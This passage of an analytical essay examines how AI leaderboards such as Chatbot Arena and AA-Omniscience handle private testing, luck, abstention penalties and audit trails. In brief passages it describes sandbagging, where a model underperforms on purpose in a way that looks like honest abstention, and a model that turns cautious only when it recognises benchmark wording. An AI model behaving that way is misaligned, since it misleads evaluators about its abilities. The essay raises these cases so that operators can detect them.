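The two sides disagreed most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported two figures, about 50 points for 20 versions and about 100 for 10. LMArena objected that the result depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own simulation gave about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena's side, also argues that the researchers mixed up the effect of choosing a version that is really better, which it describes as part of a benchmark's job, with the effect of choosing a lucky score, which shrinks as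 votes accumulate.

The arithmetic supports LMArena. The best of 50 equally good entries will, on average, score about 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a spread of about 27 points, and most of that spread would have to come from real differences between versions. But a real difference on Arena isn't necessarily a general improvement, as the MMLU results above show.

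LMArena also rejected the training experiment as evidence about its rankings, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts judged by a model. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure comes from ordinary models and may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment shows that training on such data helps on similar prompts, but the effect on actual votes is uncertain.

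LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and it promised to mark retired models clearly. It defended testing before release in general. According to The Decoder, LMArena thinks it is good to help models suit millions of people's preferences.

None of this explains why a developer should be able to keep its weaker scores secret. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, made this complaint about the operators' first responses in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). He wanted each leading model to have a footnote giving the number of versions its developer had tested and all of their scores.

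### What Arena's rules allow in 2026

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated policy that appears to be current.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Developers can withdraw unreleased models and receive those results privately. Once a test of a public model begins, Arena completes it and publishes the score. |
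| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time per developer | Developers can test multiple versions, "subject to our system's constraints". There is no stated limit. |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena can retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or both worse and more expensive than others. There are no quotas. |
| Show the pairs of models that would reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for integrity and user experience. |
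| List every removed model | Arena keeps a public list of models it has retired from voting. |

Arena has therefore adopted the last recommendation and moved part of the way on sampling, but it still allows private selection.

Arena's main safeguard is to collect new votes. In 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena marked the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The 2026 policy covers every model that was tested anonymously, but requires only "enough" fresh votes. How well this works depends on whether Arena still counts the old votes. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high by luck and Arena adds 2,000 new votes, the score is still about 6.6 points too high. Counting only the new votes removes that error completely. Arena can do this. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it recalculated Claude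 Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards in July 2026 using only votes from July 1 onward.

### How much luck could add to an abstention score

A benchmark with a fixed set of questions gets no new votes, so a version that does well because the questions happen to suit it keeps that advantage unless the operator adds new questions.

But the advantage is small if the test is large. With 6,000 questions, as in the original *AA-Omniscience*, the standard error of a net score is at most 100/√6,000, or 1.3 points. The table shows the largest expected gains for equally good versions, using the two correlations that Yang and Chen measured.

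| Versions entered | Independent luck | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 points | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

With 3,000 questions, as in v1.1, these numbers would be about 1.4 times as large. The correlations come from accuracy scores, and versions that differ in how readily they abstain could be less correlated. Even so, selection by luck could decide which of several closely scored models ranks first, but it couldn't put a mediocre model there.

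Even when each developer enters only once, the leader of any large ranking is likely to have been lucky, an effect called the winner's curse. The effect is much larger on smaller tests. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly ranked the models on smaller random samples of the tasks and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. After adjusting for the smaller sample size, they estimated that the top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest overstatement on a test with only 50 tasks.

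To check the method, they chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored those winners on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI later abandoned, it lowered the leaders' score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in that test's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

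These problems also affect private benchmarks, because they can arise even when nobody has seen the questions. Using more questions helps, but it takes about four times as many to halve the expected overstatement of the winner's score.

Yang and Chen found that many differences in rank mean little, even before accounting for hidden entries. They examined 394 pairs of neighboring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of models with public weights. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was not statistically convincing. Hidden entries matter for the few leads that pass this test. A single entry needs a lead of about 1.6 standard errors, but the best of 27 versions needs about 2.9 if the correlation among their scores is unknown, because each extra version is another chance to pass by luck.

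An operator could remove the effect of selection by retesting the chosen version on reserve questions that it has never used. But a reserve of 1,500 questions has a standard error of up to 2.6 points, which is at least as large as the gain from 27 entries in the table. The new score would be fair on average but less precise, so a small reserve is better for catching a suspicious drop than for replacing the original score.

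### Tuning a model to the penalty

An entrant in an abstention test can gain far more by changing when its model answers. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 400 of them, and a 60%, 30% and 10% chance on three groups of 200. Its developer can set a cut-off for answering through training, a filter on the model's confidence, or a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's question). The table shows the score per hundred questions at three penalties.

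| When the model answers | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 56 | 12 | −76 |
| When at least 50% sure | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| When at least 75% sure | 36 | 32 | 24 |

At a penalty of 1, the 50% cut-off raises the net score by 24 points without adding to the model's knowledge. That is roughly ten times as much as luck could add with 27 entries. A gain of this size is realistic, since answering only when two attempts agreed raised GPT-5's net score by 23 points in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues described earlier.

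Limits on entries won't prevent this, because a developer can find a good cut-off with public questions or its own. The operator shouldn't want to prevent it in general either, because the penalty is meant to persuade developers to make models abstain when they are likely to be wrong.

Tuning a model for a ranking becomes gaming when users don't get the benefit. The clearest case is when a developer enters a different version from the one it releases. In April 2025, the Llama 4 model in Arena's ranking turned out to be a version customized to appeal to human voters. Arena's operators added the public version and said Meta should have made the customization clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer could do the same on an abstention test by entering its model with a cautious system prompt that it leaves out of the product.

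Arena has changed its rules on system prompts. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, allowed a developer to choose the system prompt for a public model. The undated policy omits this provision. Under both versions, a developer that wants its score published before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested.

Other cases are less clear. A 50% confidence cut-off that works on every kind of question, and that customers also get, is a real improvement for people whose stakes match a penalty of 1, but it's much too low for a hospital that needs 90% confidence. The same model would score poorly at a penalty of 9, so testing at several penalties shows how widely the improvement applies. But a model that becomes cautious only when it recognizes the benchmark's instructions helps nobody. The operator can look for this by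 varying the wording, as suggested earlier, and by embedding some of the questions in ordinary conversations.

A weak model with a negative net score can also climb the rankings by never answering. A second run in which the model must always give its best guess would show how much it knows. If accuracy on that run stays the same between two versions while the net score rises, the developer has improved the model's decisions about when to answer, or at least moved its cut-off closer to the best one for the penalty used.

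### Why rankings may be sturdier than scores

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that the order of models often holds up on new data even when their scores don't. He acknowledges the criticism that benchmarks encourage gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

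His best example involves ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that drove progress in image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from messy web data, matching only ImageNet's size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the scores changed but the designs ranked in the same order, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

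This is good evidence that years of competition on one test needn't spoil its ranking, but it is weaker evidence about abstention. The ImageNot researchers retrained each design on the new data, whereas a language model leaderboard ranks finished products, whose developers may have tuned them for that leaderboard. The order in an abstention ranking also depends on the penalty, as the comparison of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus showed, so it can be stable only among tests with similar scoring. Within those limits, Hardt's argument fits the arithmetic above, because a point or two of luck mostly reorders models with close scores and leaves the broad order intact.

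Hardt also helped design a way for developers to enter often while learning little from chance variation in their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses competitions in which teams submit repeatedly and use each score to improve the next entry. Its method compares each new result with the team's previous best. If the new result is better by more than a set margin, the team sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the team sees its old score again.

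With a margin of 3 points, for example, a developer whose versions scored 39.4, 41.0, 40.2 and 44.7 would see 39, 39, 39 and 45. The developer couldn't tell that the second version had scored slightly higher than the first, so it couldn't build on a gain that might have been luck.

Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the displayed best score grows very slowly with the number of entries, even if a team tries to exploit the feedback. Increasing the entries from 27 to 2,700 multiplies their limit on the error by about 1.3. With ordinary feedback, the error can grow with the square root of the number of entries, so the same increase can multiply it by 10. However, their limit is loose. Ignoring constants, it is about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 27 entries and 6,000 questions, far larger than the luck calculated above. The method is therefore most useful against hundreds or thousands of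 entries.

They also applied it to real submissions from a competition hosted on Kaggle. The resulting ranking was very close to Kaggle's own, partly because the teams' repeated submissions had caused little distortion. This supports Hardt's view that ordinary competition is often less damaging than the worst case.

The Ladder works less well if one entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Code names could have the same effect on a language model leaderboard if the operator treated each one as a separate entrant.

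### Entry rules

These findings support the following rules for an abstention benchmark:

- **Limit entries per company and per release.** A limit of three at a time would still allow 27 versions in nine rounds. With three in total, luck adds at most about 1.1 points on 6,000 questions. The limit has to cover all of a company's accounts and code names.
- **Publish every completed score.** Unreleased models can keep their code names until launch, which protects product plans. Each published model should show how many versions its developer tested. Yang and Chen also suggest asking for a record of how the developer fixed its set of candidates before seeing any results, because a count alone doesn't show that it did so.
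- **Give limited feedback before release.** During private testing, developers should see a new score only when it clearly beats their previous best. Released models need exact scores, including when a new model is worse than the old one.
- **Test what users get.** After launch, the operator should run the public version with its normal system prompt and settings, and replace the earlier score if the two differ by more than chance would explain.
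- **Allow tuning, but expose it.** The operator should score each model at several penalties and publish its accuracy when it has to guess.
- **Show ties.** Models whose scores differ by no more than luck could explain should share a rank. Xu and colleagues' method put 13 of the 173 models on SWE-bench Verified in the leading group.

Singh and colleagues' recommendations on sampling and equal removal of models matter less for a test with fixed questions, because every model answers the same questions and each model's score doesn't depend on which others remain in the ranking.

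## What is being ranked, and how the record is kept

Leaderboards usually label each row with a model's name, but each score is for that model running with particular settings. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the top three places on *AA-Omniscience* v1.1 because Artificial Analysis lists it separately at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

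| Configuration | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max effort | 79% | 12% | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, xhigh effort | 78% | 13% | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 77% | 13% | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 4–5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 48% | 2% | 46 |

The Gemini rows use figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the other published numbers.

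### Reasoning effort

Effort makes little difference to Fable's results in the table, but it may matter much more for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% at high effort in October and 4% at medium effort in December. Both figures come from v1.1, so a change of questions can't explain the gap. Google could have updated the model in between, since it was still rolling Carbon out to selected users in October. Alternatively, longer reasoning may lead the model to plausible answers to questions on which it would otherwise abstain.

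The lower rate doesn't necessarily make medium effort the better choice. If Carbon's accuracy at medium effort were 50%, for example, it would answer 2% of all questions wrongly and have a net score of 48, below its 54 at high effort. Medium effort would then be better only if the penalty for an error were above about 3.

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at max effort on the general index that Artificial Analysis compiles from nine tests. Its average cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. A company that picks the model for its max-effort score but runs it at low effort to save money won't get the performance that score measures.

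More effort can also lower a score. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scores 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents. With 500 attempts per model, a gap that large would occur by chance no more than about 6% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that the highest setting gives a model's best score, and should also test at least the default setting, which most users get.

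### Fallbacks, routers and hosts

The Fable rows are also labelled "Default Fallback", which apparently means that another model answers some requests under Anthropic's default settings. If that model answered 3% of the questions, the net score could differ by up to 6 points from what Fable would score alone, since each question scores between −1 and +1. The real effect is probably much smaller because both models would get many of the same questions right. The operator could settle this by naming the second model and publishing how many questions it answered.

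Some services route every request, such as GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which divides programming work between models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis ranks it only 2 points below Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at half the cost per task. Comparing a service that can draw on several models with a single model seems unfair, and the result is weak evidence about any one model. But customers buy services and may not care which model wrote an answer.

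Both kinds of row are useful if the ranking labels them. The distinction matters especially for abstention because a service can add caution outside the model. For example, it could send each question to two models and reply "I don't know" whenever they disagree, much like the consistency check described earlier. Customers of that service would benefit, but a developer who built a product on either model alone would not.

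A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Anyone may run a model with public weights, and hosts compress the weights or limit the length of responses to save money. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 hosted versions of six open models with copies that the company runs itself, and finds that 24 of the hosted versions score statistically lower. If the comparison uses ordinary 95% intervals, chance would produce only two or three such results. None of the index's three component tests measures abstention, but a length limit could easily distort an abstention score, because a grader may record a response that is cut off before the answer as "not attempted".

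Developers' announcements often mix results from different setups. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables that four companies published alongside new models in one week of September. Anthropic and Meta both reported scores on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks in simulated business software.

| Reported by | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26.9% | 19.6% |
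| Meta | 50.3% | 46.7% |

Anthropic and Meta both report a higher score for Opus 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a third company copied Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 and Meta's for GPT-5.6 Sol, its table would put GPT-5.6 Sol 20 points ahead. Marie suspects that the companies' figures differ because of the test version, the scoring, the budget or the harness, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and controls when it has to stop. He thinks it is fine to quote another company's result if the source and setup are clear. The danger is that a company will run its new model with carefully chosen settings and compare it with old results for rival models.

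A simple question-and-answer test needs less software, but its instructions still affect the results. In Moon's experiments, adding one line greatly changed the abstention rates, so the record of an abstention score has to include the full prompt.

### When one run is enough

A model can answer a question on one run and abstain on the next, even with identical settings. Artificial Analysis publishes its settings in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0 for ordinary models and normally to 0.6 for reasoning models. It runs several of its smaller tests three or five times but asks the 3,000 questions of *AA-Omniscience* v1.1 only once.

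The justification comes from the original test of 6,000 questions. According to *AA-Omniscience*, the company ran a sample of models ten times each, and every model's index had a standard deviation below 0.005. The paper doesn't give a unit, but the figure must be a fraction, which makes the limit 0.5 points on the scale from −100 to 100. If it were in points, practically nothing could have changed across the ten runs, because changing a single abstention to a correct answer moves the score by 0.017 points.

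This is good enough for ranking models by their totals. With half as many questions, the limit would rise to about 0.7 points, and to about 1 point for the difference between two runs. Fable's one-point lead at xhigh effort over high effort could therefore disappear on a rerun, but its three-point lead at max probably wouldn't. The ten-run check used models from 2025, so the company should repeat it with current ones.

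A stable total can still hide very unstable answers. Imagine a model that, on 3,600 of the 6,000 questions, is equally likely to abstain or to give a wrong answer. Each of these questions contributes a variance of 0.25, so if the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the total is:

100 × √(3,600 × 0.25)/6,000 = 0.5 points

The model would be tossing a coin on 60% of the test, and ten repeated totals would barely show it.

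Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, measures this kind of inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues repeated every question in their families of four and compared how often a model succeeded at least once in four tries with how often it succeeded consistently. The gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across models. The five best models scored 100% on the first measure and 80.5% to 92.4% on the second.

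Those results concern correct answers, but the same approach works for abstention. For example, two models might each abstain on 90% of unanswerable questions in a single run. Model A always abstains on nine tenths of the questions and never on the rest, while Model B has a 90% chance of abstaining on each question.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained in one run | 90% | 90% |
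| Abstained in all four runs | 90% | 66% |
| Abstained in at least one of four runs | 90% | Almost 100% |

A company could find the questions that model A fails on and add a warning or a filter. Model B is harder to protect against because it might invent an answer to any unanswerable question, even one it abstained on yesterday. If a thousand owners ask model B for a prednisone dose without giving their dog's weight, about a hundred of them will get an invented dose.

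Running all 3,000 questions four times would take 12,000 responses. Running them all once and a random 500 of them three more times would take 4,500. The repeated questions give an estimate of the share of questions on which a model is inconsistent, with a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points.

Running each question more times can't make up for having too few questions or unrepresentative ones. When a long-document test in the Endpoint Accuracy Index went from 10 runs per question to 25, its average 95% interval narrowed from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. The extra runs alone would have narrowed it to about ±3.0, and corrected answer keys and a new grader may explain the rest. An interval that reflects only repeated runs will be narrow even if the test's few questions are unrepresentative.

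*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the exam's intervals come from resampling whole families of questions 10,000 times. Treating the four questions in a family as unrelated would overstate how much independent evidence the test contains. For the same reason, intervals for an abstention benchmark made of matched answerable and unanswerable questions should come from resampling whole pairs.

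### When the test changes

Dropping easy questions, as Artificial Analysis did for *AA-Omniscience* v1.1, lowers scores even if the models are no worse. If an operator deletes a fraction r of the questions, and a model had answered all of those correctly, then:

new net score = (old net score − 100r)/(1 − r)

With r = 10%, the effect is larger on weak models.

| Old net score | New net score | Change |
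|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56 | −4 |
| 40 | 33 | −7 |
| 20 | 11 | −9 |
| −10 | −22 | −12 |

The order stays the same, but the gaps between models widen by about 11%. The hallucination rate doesn't change, because it excludes correct answers.

The actual revision involved other changes too, so it won't follow this formula exactly. The average drop of 2 points was well above the median of 0.6, which suggests that a few models fell much further than the rest. Artificial Analysis shows each model's score on both versions, so readers can see which ones did. Large drops among weak models would fit the formula, but a large drop in a strong, recent model would be more suspicious because it might have memorized some of the old public questions.

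An operator can also link old results to new ones by running a group of models on both versions and fitting a line to the pairs of scores. If three models went from 20 to 11, 40 to 33 and 60 to 56, a model that scored 50 on the old test would probably get about 44 on the new one. The estimate is least reliable for models that are unlike those in the group or whose scores fall outside its range, so operators should label it as an estimate.

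The operator has to make these runs when the version changes, because developers eventually withdraw closed models. Open models can be used to link versions later if the operator keeps the weights and runs them itself. Artificial Analysis did something similar for its Endpoint Accuracy Index, scoring 48 hosted models and reference copies under both versions. The overall index moved by 1.6 points on average among the 45 hosted models with scores under both.

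If an operator has only deleted questions or corrected answer keys, it can recalculate every past score from the stored responses, even for models that no longer exist. If it adds or rewords a question, it has to query the models again.

Keeping a test stable lets readers compare a new model with last month's, but it also leaves known faults in place. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis said that it had held back updates to its general index to keep it stable during major model launches. It then issued an interim version because models were improving quickly. For an abstention benchmark, it makes sense to announce dates for new questions in advance and to correct a wrong label as soon as someone confirms the error.

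### What the record should contain

A shared benchmark could publish the following for every score, with the entries that apply to the whole test in one place.

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date, effort, host, and whether the public can use it |
| Setup | Full prompt, tools, temperature, output limit, number of runs, any fallback model |
| Failures | Questions that a filter blocked or that never got a response |
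| Responses | Each response and its label, or only the labels for private questions |
| Corrections | Old label, new label, reason, date, effect on scores |
| Removed entries | Name, last score, date and reason for removal |
| Question history | Who or what wrote the questions, and which models the authors used to select them |
| Interests | Funders, customers among the ranked developers, staff ties, and anyone outside who saw private questions |

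Failed requests need their own row because they can be mistaken for abstentions. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews any question that still fails, and doesn't publish results with persistent technical problems. It says that questions blocked by every available service may lower a closed model's score, though not materially. In an abstention test, a blocked question lowers accuracy if the model would have answered it correctly. But if the operator counts the blocked question as an abstention, the model can't get it wrong, so a provider with a sensitive filter could get a lower hallucination rate without changing the model.

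Corrections usually have little effect on the score of a large test. Reversing a wrong label on one of 3,000 questions moves a net score by at most 0.07 points, so it takes at least 15 corrections to move it by one point. The effect can be much larger on a small test. Artificial Analysis corrected two answer keys in the long-document test mentioned above. Judging by its name, AA-LCR-25, the test has 25 questions, so the two corrections could change a raw score by up to 8 points. The company warns readers not to compare the old and new raw scores.

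If Chatbot Arena had published a list of removed entries, people would have noticed its unannounced removals much sooner. Such a list also helps readers judge whether a model was removed because nobody can run it any more or because its developer disliked the result.

A record of how questions were chosen can reveal a non-financial bias. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question for Humanity's First Exam only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Questions kept because a particular model failed them tend to be hard for that model and closely related ones. If a test kept only the questions one model always fails, that model would score zero, even if it could answer as many other questions as its rivals. Using models from several developers reduces this bias, but a developer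 outside the panel may still have an advantage.

Google DeepMind also develops some of the models it ranks in that exam. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the selection panel included the company's own products, but readers need to know about the connection, as they do with the comparison of document-search systems by three CustomGPT.ai employees. An operator that sells services to developers should say which of the ranked developers are its customers, since readers can learn little about who pays for the work from an independent name on the website.

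### The cost of an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, any requirements missing from the tasks, the precautions against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, each model would get a second score on that part.

Researchers have made similar complaints for years. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, warned that a lack of standard guidelines threatened leaderboard transparency. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists the opaque selection of test data as a structural flaw. Official guidance, such as the NIST document quoted earlier, is still at an early stage.

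*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, adds two concerns that an audit of the questions alone would miss. The first is sandbagging, in which a developer deliberately makes a model underperform. If the model declines questions it could answer, the results look exactly like honest abstention. The second is "safetywashing", in which a developer presents general progress as progress in safety because scores for the two rise together. A higher net score can come entirely from knowing more facts, so an abstention leaderboard has to show accuracy alongside the net score.

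OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro show both the value and the limits of Ganhotra's norm. The audits led OpenAI to stop recommending either test, but the company didn't publish a label for each task, so outsiders can't remove the faulty tasks and recalculate the scores. Ganhotra points out that outsiders know even less about companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how it was checked.

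A full audit takes a lot of work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews by engineers to cover 138 tasks, and reviewing every question in a 3,000-question factual test twice would take 6,000. An operator can instead estimate the fault rate from a random sample. If two people check 300 questions and find nine faulty, the estimated rate is about 3%, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.5% to 5.5%. The reviewers can then concentrate on questions where several leading models give the same answer but the answer key differs.

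Even 600 reviews may be too many for a small university group with a good idea for a test. Barring it from publishing a ranking would favor large companies, which can afford audits and often keep their evidence private. A better rule would let anyone publish unaudited scores if they are clearly labeled, and require an audit before a popular index or a government buyer relies on them.

Secrecy is the harder problem, because the most convincing audit trail would show outsiders every question. Humanity's First Exam compromises by publishing 112 of its 544 questions and keeping 432 private, as Rojas reports. The public questions are a balanced sample, so outsiders can use them to estimate the quality of the rest. But even if they found no faults in those 112, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 2.7%, or higher if faults cluster within a family.

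An operator can also publish a hash of each private question and its label before testing begins. A hash is a short string calculated from a text, and changing a single character produces a different hash. When the operator retires and releases a question, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody altered the question or label after seeing the results. The operator should add some random characters to each text before hashing it, or outsiders could test guesses about the wording against the published hashes.

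Google DeepMind began piloting another approach in August. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as a way to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models by using cryptographically secure environments. In principle, a protected computer can run a test without showing the questions to the developer or the model's weights to the tester, which would keep private questions off the developer's ordinary servers. It wouldn't reveal errors in the answer key, so someone independent would still have to read the questions.

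## Getting abstention into the rankings people follow

Even a carefully designed and audited abstention benchmark may change nothing if developers and buyers follow other rankings. Operators can get abstention into those rankings by rescoring tests that people already use, or by adding an abstention measure to a composite index, which combines several tests into one number.

Kalai and colleagues favor rescoring existing benchmarks, arguing that even an ideal hallucination test "may still be outweighed" by a cautious model's lower scores on most other benchmarks. OpenAI contrasts this with chatbots' minor habit of opening too many replies with "Certainly", which one extra test can fix because dropping the word barely affects other scores. A model that abstains when unsure, however, loses some lucky guesses on every accuracy test, so abstaining raises its score on the hallucination test but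 lowers its scores on many others.

When it launched *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis justified treating factual questions separately by arguing that a model should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as coding new features, an attempt that might fail is still useful. This is a fair objection to rescoring every benchmark. A programmer can run code and discard it if it fails, whereas someone who reads a false legal citation may never learn that it is false. But faulty code doesn't always fail visibly, and OpenAI names the coding test SWE-bench as one that should penalize errors.

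### What the popular benchmarks reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how four influential leaderboards treated abstention. Two combined existing benchmarks, and the other two ranked models on their own benchmarks.

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, BBH, MATH (hardest level), MuSR |
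| SWE-bench | SWE-bench |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam |

Of the ten benchmarks, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' messages from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore still score lower than an invented answer.

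The survey's sample of ten benchmarks is small. Three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' hallucinations, but anyone can check the scoring rules. The survey's age is a bigger limitation. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and Artificial Analysis has since dropped MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam from its main index.

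*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) makes the same case about four older benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, the coding test HumanEval, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best ending for a passage. None gives credit for abstaining, and a blind guess on MMLU or HellaSwag earns a quarter of a point on average. Rescoring these benchmarks would not change Artificial Analysis' ranking because its current index includes none of them, although Ravikumar says the four dominate leaderboards.

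### What rescoring would involve

An operator can't simply apply a penalty to old results. If a model answered every question and got a share C right, its score with a penalty of L is:

C − L × (1 − C) = (1 + L) × C − L

This rises steadily with C, so the models stay in the same order. To change the ranking, the operator has to rerun the models and give them a chance to abstain.

SimpleQA is an exception because its graders recorded abstentions from the start. Ravikumar rescored eight models from SimpleQA's 2024 results. Four of the models appear below, with their ranks among all eight.

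| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score at L = 1 (rank) | Score at L = 2 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |

At a penalty of 2, the top model correctly answers about one question in eighteen, and a model that never answered would rank above it. Ravikumar accepts that such a ranking is a poor measure of ability, and wants operators to publish scores at many penalties along with each model's abstention rate.

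OpenAI wants rescored tests to use open rubrics, partly because developers are unlikely to agree on the right penalty for a hidden rule but can all follow a stated one, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. The operator could also keep a version with no penalty to continue reporting accuracy. Scores on that version wouldn't exactly match the old ones, because asking for a best guess can raise accuracy, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 in the open-rubric experiment.

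Errors in the answer key distort a net score more as the penalty rises. Ravikumar cites an estimate that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. If the key marked the true answer wrong on all of those questions, a model that answered everything truthfully would score 35 at a penalty of 9. The real effect would be smaller because some errors don't change the answer, but an operator should still correct the key before adding a large penalty.

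Artificial Analysis has rescored one existing test in a related way. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work, now gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The change removes the benefit of padding a document with invented details, but it doesn't reward a model for admitting a gap, because a document that omits something required also fails. The test is also not part of the company's main index.

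### Adding abstention to a composite index

The other approach leaves existing tests unchanged. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5 of its Intelligence Index combines nine tests, and *AA-Omniscience* v1.1 contributes 15% of the total, with 10% from accuracy and 5% from the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate).

A model that knows the answers to half of 100 questions and guesses on the rest with a 10% success rate gets 55 right and 45 wrong. It never abstains, so wrong answers make up all of its responses that aren't correct, and its hallucination rate is 100%. If it abstains on the questions it doesn't know, its accuracy falls to 50% and its hallucination rate to zero.

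- Accuracy: 10% × (50 − 55) = −0.5 index points
- Non-hallucination: 5% × (100 − 0) = +5 index points

Abstaining therefore raises the model's index score by 4.5 points. If the whole 15% depended on accuracy, abstaining would lower the score by 0.75 points. When the company added the test to the index in January 2026, accuracy and hallucination counted for 6.25% each, according to VentureBeat. The weights have since changed, and the table shows how many points the test would contribute to the same model's score under each set.

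| Accuracy and non-hallucination weights | Guesses | Abstains | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% and 6.25% (January 2026) | 3.44 | 9.38 | +5.94 |
| 8% and 4% (June 2026) | 4.40 | 8.00 | +3.60 |
| 10% and 5% (since September 2026) | 5.50 | 10.00 | +4.50 |
| 15% and 0% (imaginary) | 8.25 | 7.50 | −0.75 |

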